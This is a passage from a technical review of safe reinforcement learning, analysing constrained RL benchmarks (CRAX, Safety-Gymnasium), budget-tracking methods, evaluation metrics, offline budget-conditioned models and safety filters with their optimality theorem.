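Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to d from either side if the algorithm knows the exact gradients and cost, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the cost gradient never vanishes. If the policy also converges, then to a first approximation no small change to the final policy can raise the return while keeping the cost at d, though that policy may not be the best safe one.

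BSPG was tested on SafetyPointGoal1, Safety-Gymnasium's version of the Level 1 Goal task with a point robot. The evaluation measured return, cost, and |C − d|, the distance between the policy's measured cost C and the budget d. BSPG earned the highest return and kept its cost near the budget, while CRPO and ESPO settled well below it.

This evidence comes from one task, and Fan and colleagues say that it doesn't establish a general ranking. The test also left out Lagrangian methods. On the corresponding CRAX task, PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version both ended at a cost of 24.9. CRPO's cost there was 24.8, so its unused budget on SafetyPointGoal1 may depend on its settings or the length of training.

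The theory doesn't cover the version Fan and colleagues tested. That version is built on PPO, scales both gradients to a standard length, limits the size of the pull, and estimates the distance to the budget with a neural network and a correction from recent episodes. They call the estimate a heuristic. They also make no claim about how many samples the algorithm needs or whether it finds the highest return when a neural network represents the policy.

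The measure |C − d| should be read alongside return and cost. With a budget of 25, policies with costs of 20 and 30 both score 5, but only the first meets the budget. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a high return. On CRAX's Level 2 Goal task, CRPO is 1.1 from the budget and FOCOPS is 0.4 from it, yet FOCOPS earns almost four times as much. On a CRAX task where a six-legged robot must keep two feet off the ground, CRPO earned 9.4 at a cost of 6.7, and P3O earned 16.6 at a cost of 12.1. P3O left half its budget unspent, but PPO earned just 16.8 at a cost of 59.5, which suggests that P3O had little return left to gain. Fan and colleagues also say that the distance alone can't stand in for return.

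### Whether an agent should spend its whole budget

If each unit of cost is a real harm, such as a collision with a person, a designer may not want an algorithm that increases it. Suppose two policies both earn a return of 30, one at a cost of 5 and the other at 25. The measure |C − d| ranks the second higher, although it does five times as much harm for the same return. Ray and colleagues' ranking would place the first higher if its cost rate during training was also lower.

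The usual reply is that the designer should have set a lower budget. A budget of 25 means that a cost of 25 is acceptable, which fits Ray and colleagues' view that safety requirements have a saturation point. An agent that ends training with a cost of 12 is safer only by accident, and the designer can't rely on that margin because a different learning rate or a longer run might raise the cost to 24.

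The earlier example with policies A, B and C shows how a designer could choose the budget. The best return rises by 1.6 per unit of budget up to 25 and by 0.4 per unit from there to 60. If the designer values the harm from each unit of cost at 1 unit of return, spending is worthwhile only up to 25. An agent that spends a full budget of 40 gains 6 more units of return than it would with a budget of 25, but does extra harm equivalent to 15 units of return. The mistake is in the choice of budget, because an agent that spent all of a budget of 25 would do exactly what the designer wants.

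This reply works only if the designer can put a value on harm and knows roughly how return grows with the budget. Designers usually don't know how return grows with the budget before training. Many budgets are also meant only as upper limits, and the 25 used in most benchmark work is a convention not based on any estimate of tolerable harm. In those cases, keeping cost below the limit is still worthwhile if it doesn't reduce return.

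BSPG can raise the cost even when a higher cost brings no extra return. Suppose the reward gradient in the example were (−5, 0), so that safer behaviour also earned more. At a cost of 20, an ordinary reward step would add 2.5 to the return and take 1.5 off the cost. BSPG would add only 1.0 to the return and raise the cost by 1.0. On the easy CRAX tasks, where even PPO stays within the budget, a pull towards a cost of 25 could add unsafe behaviour that the best policy doesn't need. A designer could avoid both problems by applying the upward pull only when the constraint is binding and the gradients conflict, which is when Fan and colleagues predict that using the spare budget can increase the return.

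Aiming exactly at the cost limit leaves no room for error. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe only if its measured cost is below 25, so FOCOPS fails at Level 1 of the Goal task with 25.1. If measurement errors are symmetric, a policy whose true cost is exactly 25 will fail this test about half the time. With a standard error of 1, a policy would need a true cost of about 23.4 to pass 95% of the time.

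## Measuring the tradeoff at one budget and at several

A comparison at a single budget can measure how much return is lost to safety only if that budget rules out the policy that would otherwise be best. Even then, it gives one return and one cost for each method, and the ranking can depend on a few tenths of a unit of cost or on one training setting. Comparing methods at several budgets gives a curve, which is more informative but mixes the effect of the constraint with the effect of imperfect learning.

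### Checking that the constraint binds

Researchers usually check whether a constraint binds by training an agent on reward alone and measuring its cost. In CRAX, PPO exceeded the cost budget of 25 in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level. The exceptions were the easiest level of Humanoid Height, with a cost of 20.2, and the two easier levels of Walker Pathway, with costs of 15.0 and 21.8.

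Methods still differed widely on those tasks. On the easiest Walker Pathway task, every method finished within the budget, but returns ranged from 877 for FOCOPS to 9,137 for P3O. PPO, which ignores cost, earned 8,262. FOCOPS therefore had a learning shortfall of at least 8,260 on a task where no conflict between reward and safety had appeared.

The way the methods in CRAX check the budget may explain part of this loss. When they update their multipliers and penalties, they compare the cost per step with the budget divided by the full episode length. For Walker Pathway, that is 25/2,000 = 0.0125 per step. A walker that falls over after 200 steps with a total cost of 5 has averaged 0.025 per step, so a method could penalise it for exceeding the budget even though its total cost was a fifth of the budget.

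The check with PPO can also be wrong. PPO may stay within the budget only because it hasn't found the best policy. On Humanoid Height, Tomilin and colleagues also trained SAC on reward alone, and SAC exceeded the limit that PPO had stayed within. PPO may also exceed the budget when the constraint isn't binding, because a better policy might also be safer, as FOCOPS's was on the second level of the Goal task.

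Whether a constraint binds also depends on the budget. PPO's policy on Humanoid Height satisfies a budget of 25 but would exceed a budget of 15. A more careful check would be to train several reward-only algorithms and compare their best return with the best return found within the budget.

### How far past the limit a policy goes

An average cost doesn't show how the cost builds up. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe this with a violation-depth profile. Let G_t be the total cost an agent has incurred by step t. For each amount of cost b, the profile is

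Ω(b) = E[Σ_t γ^t · 1{G_t ≥ b}],

where γ is the discount factor and 1{G_t ≥ b} equals 1 if the total has reached b and 0 if it hasn't. The profile is the discounted number of steps that the agent spends with at least b units of cost behind it.

If an episode has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, then the scaled profile (1 − γ)·Ω(b) is the probability that the total cost has reached b by the time the episode stops. The area under this curve is the expected discounted cost, which a discounted CMDP limits.

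Two policies can have the same area and very different profiles. Suppose γ = 0.99, and one policy incurs a cost of 1 at every step while another incurs 2 at every step in half of its episodes and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected discounted cost of 100.

| Accumulated cost b | Chance of reaching b, steady policy | Chance of reaching b, uneven policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
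| 200 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The uneven policy reaches a cost of 25 less often than the steady policy but reaches very high costs more often. A designer worried about rare, extreme episodes would prefer the steady policy, although a budget on average cost does not distinguish between them.

Milosevic and colleagues developed the profile to predict where their method would agree with an ordinary cost budget. The method treats each violation as though it ends the episode with probability 1 − exp(−λc), where c is the violation's cost, so violations reduce the value of all later reward. It constrains the probability of surviving until the random stopping time instead of setting a cost budget. With λ = 0.01, the survival probability is about 0.50 for the steady policy and 0.67 for the uneven one, so the method would rate the uneven policy as safer even though both have the same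 expected cost.

They prove that the two kinds of constraint agree if the profile falls exponentially and starts at the full height of 1/(1 − γ). The steady policy's profile nearly meets these conditions. The uneven policy's profile also falls exponentially, but starts at half the required height. On Safety-Gymnasium, they measured the profiles of SAC agents trained on reward alone. The profile for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with a speed limit, was close to the required form. CarButton's profile was nearly exponential but had the wrong scale. With a fixed λ, one version of their method either failed to meet the cost limit on CarButton or lost most of its reward.

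A running robot that ignores a speed limit probably exceeds it on almost every step, so its cost would build up steadily. A car that drives between buttons meets hazards more irregularly, and the number it meets may vary a lot between layouts.

A profile describes only the policy that produced it, so it can't measure how much reward is lost by imposing the constraint. On the easiest Goal task, for example, an agent goes far past the limit without the constraint but loses almost no reward when it has to stay within the limit.

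### The CRAX ranking at one budget

For their main comparison, Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods and PPO on all 24 combinations of task and level. They gave each method ten runs of 500 million steps per combination and averaged the final policy's results over 128 episodes. In each combination, the winner was the policy with the highest return among those with a cost below 25.

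The seven include P3O, which raises or lowers its penalty on cost depending on whether the agent is over the budget, and PPOSauté, CRAX's version of Sauté RL, which shows the agent its remaining budget and penalises the agent once the budget runs out.

The table gives the published results, followed by a recalculation that accepts costs of up to 25.5 as safe.

| Method | Wins | Share of settings safe | Wins, limit 25.5 | Share safe, limit 25.5 |
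|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 | 75% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 | 92% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 75% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 88% |
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

P3O has the most wins and PPO-Lagrangian is the safest, but no method is best on every task. P3O wins on all three levels of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to keep some of its feet off the ground. FOCOPS wins on all three levels of Point Push, but robots trained with it hardly move on the walking tasks.

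Allowing an overshoot of just half a unit, or 2% of the budget, gives CRPO as many wins as FOCOPS. CRPO is designed to work close to the limit, and four of its ten failures had costs between 25.0 and 25.3.

A count of wins also doesn't show how large each win was or why it happened. PPO and PPO-Lagrangian have two wins each, but both of PPO's came on tasks where it happened to stay within the budget. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, P3O won with a return of 0.1 because every other method that stayed within the budget scored 0.0. PPO scored 15.6 there at a cost of 135.9. None of the safe methods had usefully learned the task, but this win counts as much as P3O's win on the hardest Goal task, where its return of 56.0 was eight times that of the only other safe policy.

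The same caution applies to PPO-Lagrangian's safety record, because a robot that stood still would also have a good record on most of these tasks. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 23 of the 24 settings, but it earned a reward of only 7.0 on the hardest Goal task.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

Two runs of the same method can produce very different policies, because each starts from a random network and collects random experience. To measure this variation, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks and calculated how the 95% confidence interval for the average result narrows with more runs. Its half-width, averaged over tasks, methods, returns and costs, was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

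The standard formula for the half-width of a confidence interval is t·s/√n, where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation across runs and t is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in s. For a 95% interval, t is 12.7 with two runs, 4.3 with three, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten. With this formula, much of the early narrowing as runs are added comes from the fall in t. After five runs t changes little, and halving the interval takes about four times as many runs.

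Three runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Point Push and the robot-arm task Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. Many published comparisons use three runs, including Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym results, although those are averaged over 18 environments, which removes some of the noise.

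With the ten runs of the main comparison, the interval's half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle and about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. P3O had the highest score on the easiest Walker Pathway task, with 9,137 to PPOSauté's 9,095. A half-width of 30% would be about 2,700 for P3O's result, so a lead of 42 is no evidence that P3O is better.

Part of the variation on the hardest tasks comes from runs in which the agent never learns a useful policy. If nine runs earn the same return and the tenth earns nothing, that failure produces a half-width of 25%. None of the ten runs then earns the mean return, so a reader would learn more from the failure rate and the typical return of the successful runs.

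### One setting that changes the order

More runs don't help if the settings favour one method. PPO and the methods built on it, but not FOCOPS, have a clip setting, which limits how much each update can gain by changing the probability of an action. At 0.3, there is no further gain from raising a probability by more than 30%, and at 0.1, by more than 10%. CRAX uses 0.3 by default, a value its developers took from software for unconstrained running tasks.

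Tomilin and colleagues varied the setting on three tasks, with three runs of 300 million steps for each value. The table shows returns on two of the tasks.

| Method | Point Push, clip 0.3 | Point Push, clip 0.1 | Reacher Reach, clip 0.3 | Reacher Reach, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 108.7 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 48.8 | 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 28.9 | 116.4 |
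| FOCOPS (no clip) | 50.3 | 50.3 | 112.9 | 112.9 |

At the standard value, FOCOPS outperforms the other three methods by a wide margin on both tasks. At the smaller value, all three outperform it on Point Push, and P3O outperforms it on Reacher Reach. Half of FOCOPS's wins in the main comparison were on Point Push, so its ranking may be largely due to a setting that made the other methods perform worse.

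FOCOPS would also improve with tuning. In a separate test with 500 million steps, loosening the limit on the size of its updates raised its return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 81.2 is still higher, but the order is uncertain because each method had only three runs and results on this task vary a lot. With its standard settings, FOCOPS earned 52.8 over the three runs of this test and 64.3 over the ten runs of the main comparison.

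Changing the settings affected cost much less. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one configuration in this sweep. The safety settings also affected return less than the general learning settings did, so much of the difference in return between safe-learning methods may come from how well each one learns the task.

PPOSauté was the exception, and its result depended heavily on the discount it applies to the budget. On Point Goal, a discount of 0.95 gave a return of 36.9 at a cost of 99.8, while 0.999 gave a return of −0.6 at a cost of 0.2. None of the tested values gave both a useful return and a cost within the limit.

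The policy that training starts from can also matter. On the hardest Walker Pathway level, agents trained under the constraint from the beginning left much of their budget unused. Agents trained on reward alone for the first half of training and under the constraint for the second half made better use of it. The same approach did not improve results on Point Goal, and when it was used on Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit.

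### What a budget sweep measures

A designer who has not chosen a budget needs to know how return changes with it. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost followed the budget, and tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased return.

This is the pattern that the concave shape of the ideal tradeoff curve predicts, but the measured curve isn't the ideal one. If R(d) is the return of the policy that the method learned at budget d, its learning shortfall is S(d) = V(d) − R(d), where V(d) is the ideal curve. The return lost by tightening the budget is then

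R(25) − R(15) = [V(25) − V(15)] + [S(15) − S(25)].

The first bracket is the extra return that the stricter budget makes impossible, and the second is the extra return that the method fails to find under that budget. If the measured loss is 16, three points from one algorithm can't show whether the task accounts for all 16, or for only 4 with the other 12 lost because the method learns a worse policy.

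A constraint that stops binding would also produce the asymmetry. If the highest-reward policy has a cost of 20, raising the budget from 25 to 35 doesn't increase the achievable reward, but lowering it to 15 reduces it. This may apply to Humanoid Height, where PPO's policy has a cost of 20.2, if that policy's reward is close to the highest possible.

The shape of a measured curve can still show a shortfall. Suppose a method earns 60 at a budget of 15, 65 at 25 and 84 at 35, and uses its full budget each time. An operator could choose between the outer two policies with equal probability before each episode, for an average reward of 72 and an average cost of 25. The policy trained for a budget of 25 is therefore at least 7 below the best achievable reward. A concave curve passes this test but could still lie far below the ideal one.

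Plotting return against the cost an agent actually incurred, as well as against the budget, would make such sweeps easier to interpret. On the easiest humanoid speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian used only 12.0 of its 25 units. If it behaved the same way at a budget of 35, a flat curve between the two budgets would show that the method wasn't using the extra budget, but wouldn't show how much return an agent could gain by using it.

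### A sweep that produced no curve

On another task, changing the budget had almost no effect. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studied a racing car in Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne environment. At the hardest level, large barriers stand in the path a fast car would take. Each step in contact with a barrier costs 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. PPO, trained on the task's own reward, had a cost of 269 and a return of only 1.3.

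To give the agent more to learn from, they added a bonus from a pretrained model that scores how well a camera image matches sentences describing a car driving safely. They then trained a Lagrangian version of PPO on the combined reward at the same three budgets as CRAX.

| Budget | Return | Cost | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 | 15.7 |
| 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 | 11.5 |

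Tetteh and Fleming conclude that this Lagrangian method offers no usable tradeoff curve in this range. This fairly describes the experiment, since none of the three policies met its budget. But the task may still have a tradeoff, since results from a method that met none of its budgets don't show the best return available within them.

The paper describes each result as a single run, but the figures at a budget of 25 match the average of three runs in its main comparison. Those three runs had a standard deviation of 6.1 in cost, about as large as the whole spread of costs in the table, so the apparent rise in cost at a budget of 35 may be noise.

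If the final costs, all above their budgets, are representative, the multiplier was still rising when training ended after a million steps, so the method hadn't settled either. CRAX trained its agents for 500 times as long. A longer run might have brought the costs down, and a plot of the multiplier at each budget would show how much the penalty had grown.

A simpler explanation for the flat return is that nearly all of it probably comes from the bonus. The bonus at each step is 0.1 times a score between 0 and 1, so an average score of 0.62 adds 62 to the return over a full episode. In one of the traffic tasks, the matching score for sentences about danger averaged about 0.60, which suggests that such scores stay near this level in most scenes. If so, a car could earn most of the 63.8 with very little progress around the track. A closely related version earned 64.3 on a track with no obstacles.

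If this reading is right, the sweep can't rule out a tradeoff between safety and performance on this task, because the measured return hardly depends on how well the car drives. Reporting the task's own reward separately from the bonus would show whether there is one.

The same difficulty affects the comparison with their full method, which averaged a return of 31.8 at a cost of 22.5 over five runs. Tetteh and Fleming argue that this result lies off the Lagrangian method's curve, and that the cost is lower because the method anticipates danger, not because it applies a tighter budget. The full method multiplies the bonus by the image model's confidence, which is between 0 and 1. An average confidence of one half would reduce the return to about 32 even if the car drove as before. The lower cost is real progress on safety, but the fall in return doesn't measure how much driving performance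 the car lost.

The three budgets tested are all below 14% of PPO's cost of 269, so the experiment covered only the strictest end of the curve. A sweep that included budgets between 35 and 269 would be more informative.

### One model for several budgets

Each point on these curves required a separate training run, so the differences between points reflect random variation between runs as well as the change in budget. Some offline reinforcement learning methods, which train a policy only on a fixed set of recorded episodes, avoid this by training one model that takes the budget as an input.

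The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) can be run at several cost budgets without retraining. It is a sequence model, like those that predict the next word in a text, but it predicts each action from the recent states and actions, the return still to be collected and the cost still to be incurred. During training, these last two numbers come from the rest of the recorded episode. When the model is in use, the operator chooses their starting values. If the operator sets the cost at 25 and the robot incurs 3, the cost input falls to 22. Starting the same model at 15, 25 and 35 gives three points on the tradeoff curve.

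*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses. First, the operator has to request a return that is achievable at the requested cost, which is hard to know in advance. Second, if few recorded episodes have a cost close to 25, the model has few examples of what to do when asked for 25. Errors matter most there because a small one can break the limit.

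Boundary-to-Region (B2R) treats the budget as a maximum instead of a target. It discards every recorded episode whose total cost exceeded the budget, then adds a constant to the cost inputs of each remaining episode so that they start at the budget. With a budget of 25, B2R discards an episode with a total cost of 40. An episode with a total cost of 10 has inputs that originally fall from 10 to 0, and B2R changes them to fall from 25 to 15. When the model later receives an input of 25, it can draw on all the safe episodes, not only those with a total cost of about 25.

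B2R prepares its data for one budget, so as the algorithm is written, each new budget needs a new training run. An operator who wants the whole tradeoff curve from one model would still need a method like CDT, which has weaker control over cost.

Su and colleagues tested B2R on 38 tasks, with three cost limits and three training runs for each. They divided costs by the limit, so a value below 1 counts as safe. B2R was safe on 35 tasks. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it averaged a normalised return of 0.42 and used 73% of the allowed cost. CDT averaged 0.54 but exceeded the limit by 6%. These averages don't show which method learns better, because CDT incurred more cost. A fairer test would lower CDT's cost limit until its cost matched B2R's and then compare the returns.

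B2R and all seven other methods failed on both circle tasks with a car, where B2R's costs were 2.14 and 1.90 times the limit. On a circle task, the most rewarding episodes lie outside the permitted area, so a model that imitates good episodes has little room for error near the boundary. With a point robot, B2R stayed within the limit on both versions of the task.

The results combine the three limits into one average, which hides the tradeoff that a budget input could reveal. A policy whose costs were 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 times the strict, middle and loose limits would average 0.9 and count as safe, even though it exceeded the strict limit by 50%. Reporting the limits separately would give three points on the tradeoff curve for each task.

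A curve from an offline model also depends on the model's training data. If the recorded episodes contain no skilful driving at low cost, the curve will fall steeply at low budgets even when a better policy exists. Using one model removes the differences between training runs, but the learning shortfall can still vary with the budget.

### Combining return and cost into one score

Researchers can rank methods on return and cost together using Pareto comparisons or weighted scores. SafeOR-Gym, a benchmark of operations-research problems, uses both.

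A Pareto comparison applies the dominance rule from Safety Gym's protocol to return and cost. One method dominates another if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto front. On CRAX's easiest Goal task, the front consists of the fixed penalty, CRPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. PPO isn't on it because FOCOPS earned a higher return at a quarter of the cost.

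A Pareto comparison doesn't require choosing how to weigh return against cost, but it often leaves several methods unranked, and tiny differences can decide which methods are on the front. CRPO is on this front only because its cost was 24.8 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 24.9. The budget also plays no part in the comparison, so a method can be on the front while exceeding the limit, as FOCOPS does here with a cost of 25.1.

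A weighted score always produces a ranking. A simple version divides return and cost by reference values to make their sizes comparable, then subtracts the scaled cost from the scaled return. The choice of reference values can change which method ranks first. The next table gives two such scores for each method on the same Goal task. Both divide return by PPO's return of 36.6, but one divides cost by PPO's cost of 100.4 and the other divides it by the budget of 25.

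| Method | Return | Cost | Score with PPO's cost as reference | Score with the budget as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 0.69 | −0.06 |
| Fixed penalty | 27.1 | 10.2 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | 0.00 | −3.02 |

The same two policies rank differently depending on whether the reference is PPO's cost or the budget. FOCOPS earns about 0.68 more units of return than the fixed penalty for each extra unit of cost. With PPO's cost as the reference, each unit of cost cancels 36.6/100.4 ≈ 0.36 units of return, so FOCOPS scores higher. With the budget as the reference, each unit cancels 36.6/25 ≈ 1.46 units of return, so the fixed penalty scores higher.

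A weighted score is therefore equivalent to the fixed-penalty objective, with the choice of reference values implicitly setting part of the weight. A method scores higher for cutting its cost from 20 to 10 even if the designer considers both acceptable, and a high enough return can offset breaking the limit.

Some scores are scaled between the best and worst results in the comparison, so each method's score depends on which others are included. If the best return and the lowest cost both score 1, the worst of each score 0, and the two count equally, FOCOPS scores 0.92 and the fixed penalty 0.50 when all eight methods on this task are included. Removing PPO and PPOSauté, whose costs are near 100, erases this lead and leaves both at about 0.50.

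## Safety filters: whether the loss of performance is unavoidable

Most of the methods compared so far build safety into the training objective, so the policy has to learn to balance return against cost. A safety filter leaves the objective unchanged and corrects unsafe actions just before the agent takes them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained with a good enough filter can perform as well as the best safe policy. The paper argues that filtering therefore does not inherently reduce performance, contrary to what researchers have often assumed.

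### How a filter checks an action

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor tests whether the next state would still be viable, meaning that some policy could keep the agent safe from then on.
3. If it would, the agent takes the proposed action. If not, the filter substitutes another action, such as the fallback policy's.

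Suppose a car is moving along a line towards a limit at position 1. It can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 1, so it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v. At position 0.4 and speed 0.9, the policy proposes full acceleration for 0.1 seconds. The car would reach 0.495 at a speed of 1 and could still stop at 0.995, so the filter accepts the action. The policy then proposes the same action again, but the car would reach 0.6 at a speed of 1.1 and could not stop before 1.205. The filter therefore makes the car brake, although it is still about half a unit from the limit.

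A filter that switches to the fallback policy would brake at full strength, while one that makes the smallest sufficient correction would brake at about 95% of that. Wang and colleagues note that switching is the least restrictive approach in principle but can cause jerky motion if the task policy keeps driving the system towards the boundary.

### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues require the probability of ever entering the unsafe set to be exactly zero. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever, and let A_safe(s) be the actions that are certain to keep it in Ω* from state s. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

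φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a

φ(s, a) = a if a is already in A_safe(s).

It therefore blocks every action that could take the agent out of Ω* and leaves all others unchanged. The filtered decision process treats this filter as part of the environment. When the policy proposes a, the next state and the reward are those of the corrected action:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

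r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It has three parts:

1. The agent never leaves Ω* during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, the policy and filter together are safe and come within ε of the best safe policy's return in the original task.

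### Why the theorem holds

The first part follows by induction, since the agent starts in Ω* and every action the filter allows keeps it there. For the second part, the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply if their other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, also hold with the filter in place.

The third part compares two equations for the highest return V(s) that the agent can collect from state s:

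filtered process: V(s) = max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)]}

original task, safe actions only: V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of {r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]}.

The filter never outputs an unsafe action and never changes a safe one, so as a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The two maxima are therefore the same. With discounting, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best filtered return equals the best safe return. The policy and filter together also earn the same return in both processes, because they take the same actions.

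Suppose an agent has three actions on the last step of an episode. An unsafe action earns 10, a safe one earns 6, and the fallback earns 4. An agent trained without the filter proposes the unsafe action, and the filter replaces it with the fallback, so the agent earns 4. An agent trained with the filter learns that proposing the unsafe action earns only 4, so it chooses the safe action and earns 6. The fallback doesn't have to be good at the task, because the policy learns to avoid triggering the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment for this reason.

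The theorem removes the drop from 6 to 4, which is a learning shortfall. The drop from 10 to 6 results from the constraint, and it remains.

### The Safety-Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks with a car robot. In the Goal task, the car drove to a fixed goal among four pillars. In the Circle task, the reward was highest when the car drove fast along a target circle. A square wall surrounded the car in both tasks, and crossing the wall or hitting a pillar counted as a violation.

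The car's observations contain at least 40 numbers, too many for an exact calculation of Ω*. Oh and colleagues instead trained a fallback policy and an estimate of each state's safety over two million simulated steps. They built two filters from these. The value-based filter relied on the safety estimate. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car safely slowed almost to a stop. A stationary car stays safe, so this check does not depend on the accuracy of the safety estimate.

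SAC trained the task policy behind each filter. The baselines were CPO and unfiltered SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filters matched SAC's return, and CPO matched it only after longer training. On Circle, the rollout-based filter had a clearly higher return than both the value-based filter and SAC. CPO's return was very low after the same number of steps but eventually reached about the same level as SAC's.

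These results support the claim that an agent can learn well behind a filter. They are weaker evidence about the total training and violations that safe learning requires, because training the filter took 13 to 20 times as many steps as training the task policy and probably involved many violations. However, the same filter can be reused for other tasks with the same robot and obstacles, so it doesn't have to be trained again for each one. The comparison with CPO is also uneven, because CPO used a smaller network and, unlike SAC, can't reuse old experience.

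The experiments do not test whether the constraint generally causes only a small loss of performance. SAC was not an unconstrained reference, because it lost all later reward when it crossed the wall, which strongly discouraged unsafe behavior. The target circle also lay inside the wall, so the most rewarding path was safe. In the CRAX circle tasks, by contrast, much or all of the target circle is outside the permitted area.

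### A test with the peak outside the safe set

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to a task where reward and safety conflict. An object moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 1 and must stay between −1 and 1. Its reward at each step is the negative of its distance from −2 or 2, whichever is nearer. A safe agent therefore receives at most −1 per step, while an unconstrained agent could stop at 2 and receive 0 from then on.

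The object is simple enough for an exact solution, so the experiment can measure the learning shortfall directly.

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained with an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO trained with a learned filter (FAITH) | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH without training through the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |
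| PPO trained with a filter from a simplified model | −241.39 | 99.95% |

With the exact filter, the shortfall is only 0.03, as the theorem predicts. But even this agent has to stay at least 1 unit from the peak, and the constraint probably causes most of its loss of 219.

The simplified filter's model ignores the limit on acceleration, so the filter has to compensate by approaching the boundary slowly, which increases the performance loss by 22. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues loosened one of the filter's settings, the return rose to −187.46, but every episode became unsafe.

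Training through the filter also helped on a circle task, where a car scored 19.2 when its policy learned with the filter in place and 9.0 when it learned without it. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering protected areas, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and was safe in 99.95% of episodes. A simplified filter with the same safety rate kept 86%. The constraint itself therefore probably reduces return only slightly on this task, and most of the simplified filter's loss was avoidable.

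In a harder version, the humanoid was pushed at the start of each episode. FAITH raised the safety rate from 22% to 85% but lowered the return from 123 to 80. The robot often fell away from the protected area instead of stepping into it to keep its balance. The theorem's perfect filter is undefined when no safe action exists, whereas FAITH's filter tries to choose the least harmful action.

### What a cautious filter costs

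A filter that rejects some safe actions can still keep the agent safe. With such a filter, the same argument shows only that the agent can match the best policy the filter allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

The earlier one-dimensional example, without its noise, shows how much worse the performance is. The reward is 1 − (x − 1)², and the filter stops the agent some distance before the true edge of the unsafe set.

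| True edge | Loss if the filter stops at the edge | Loss if it stops 0.1 early | Loss if it stops 0.2 early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping 0.1 early quadruples the loss when the edge is at 0.9, but changes nothing when the edge is at 2, because the agent has no reason to go that far. In general, if the edge is a distance c short of the peak, stopping m early adds 2cm + m² to the loss. Stopping 0.1 early would therefore add 0.11 if the edge were at 0.5, where the reward is steeper.

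The extra 0.03 at an edge of 0.9 is a learning shortfall, since a safe policy exists that avoids it. But further training of the task policy cannot recover it, so the designer has to improve the filter.

### How designers obtain permissive filters

The most direct way to make a filter permissive is to calculate Ω*. Reachability analysis gives each state a value, which is the agent's smallest future distance from the unsafe set if it does its best to stay away. States with a value of at least zero form Ω*. A conventional solver stores these values on a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 81 points per variable, three variables need about 530,000 grid points and six need about 280 billion.

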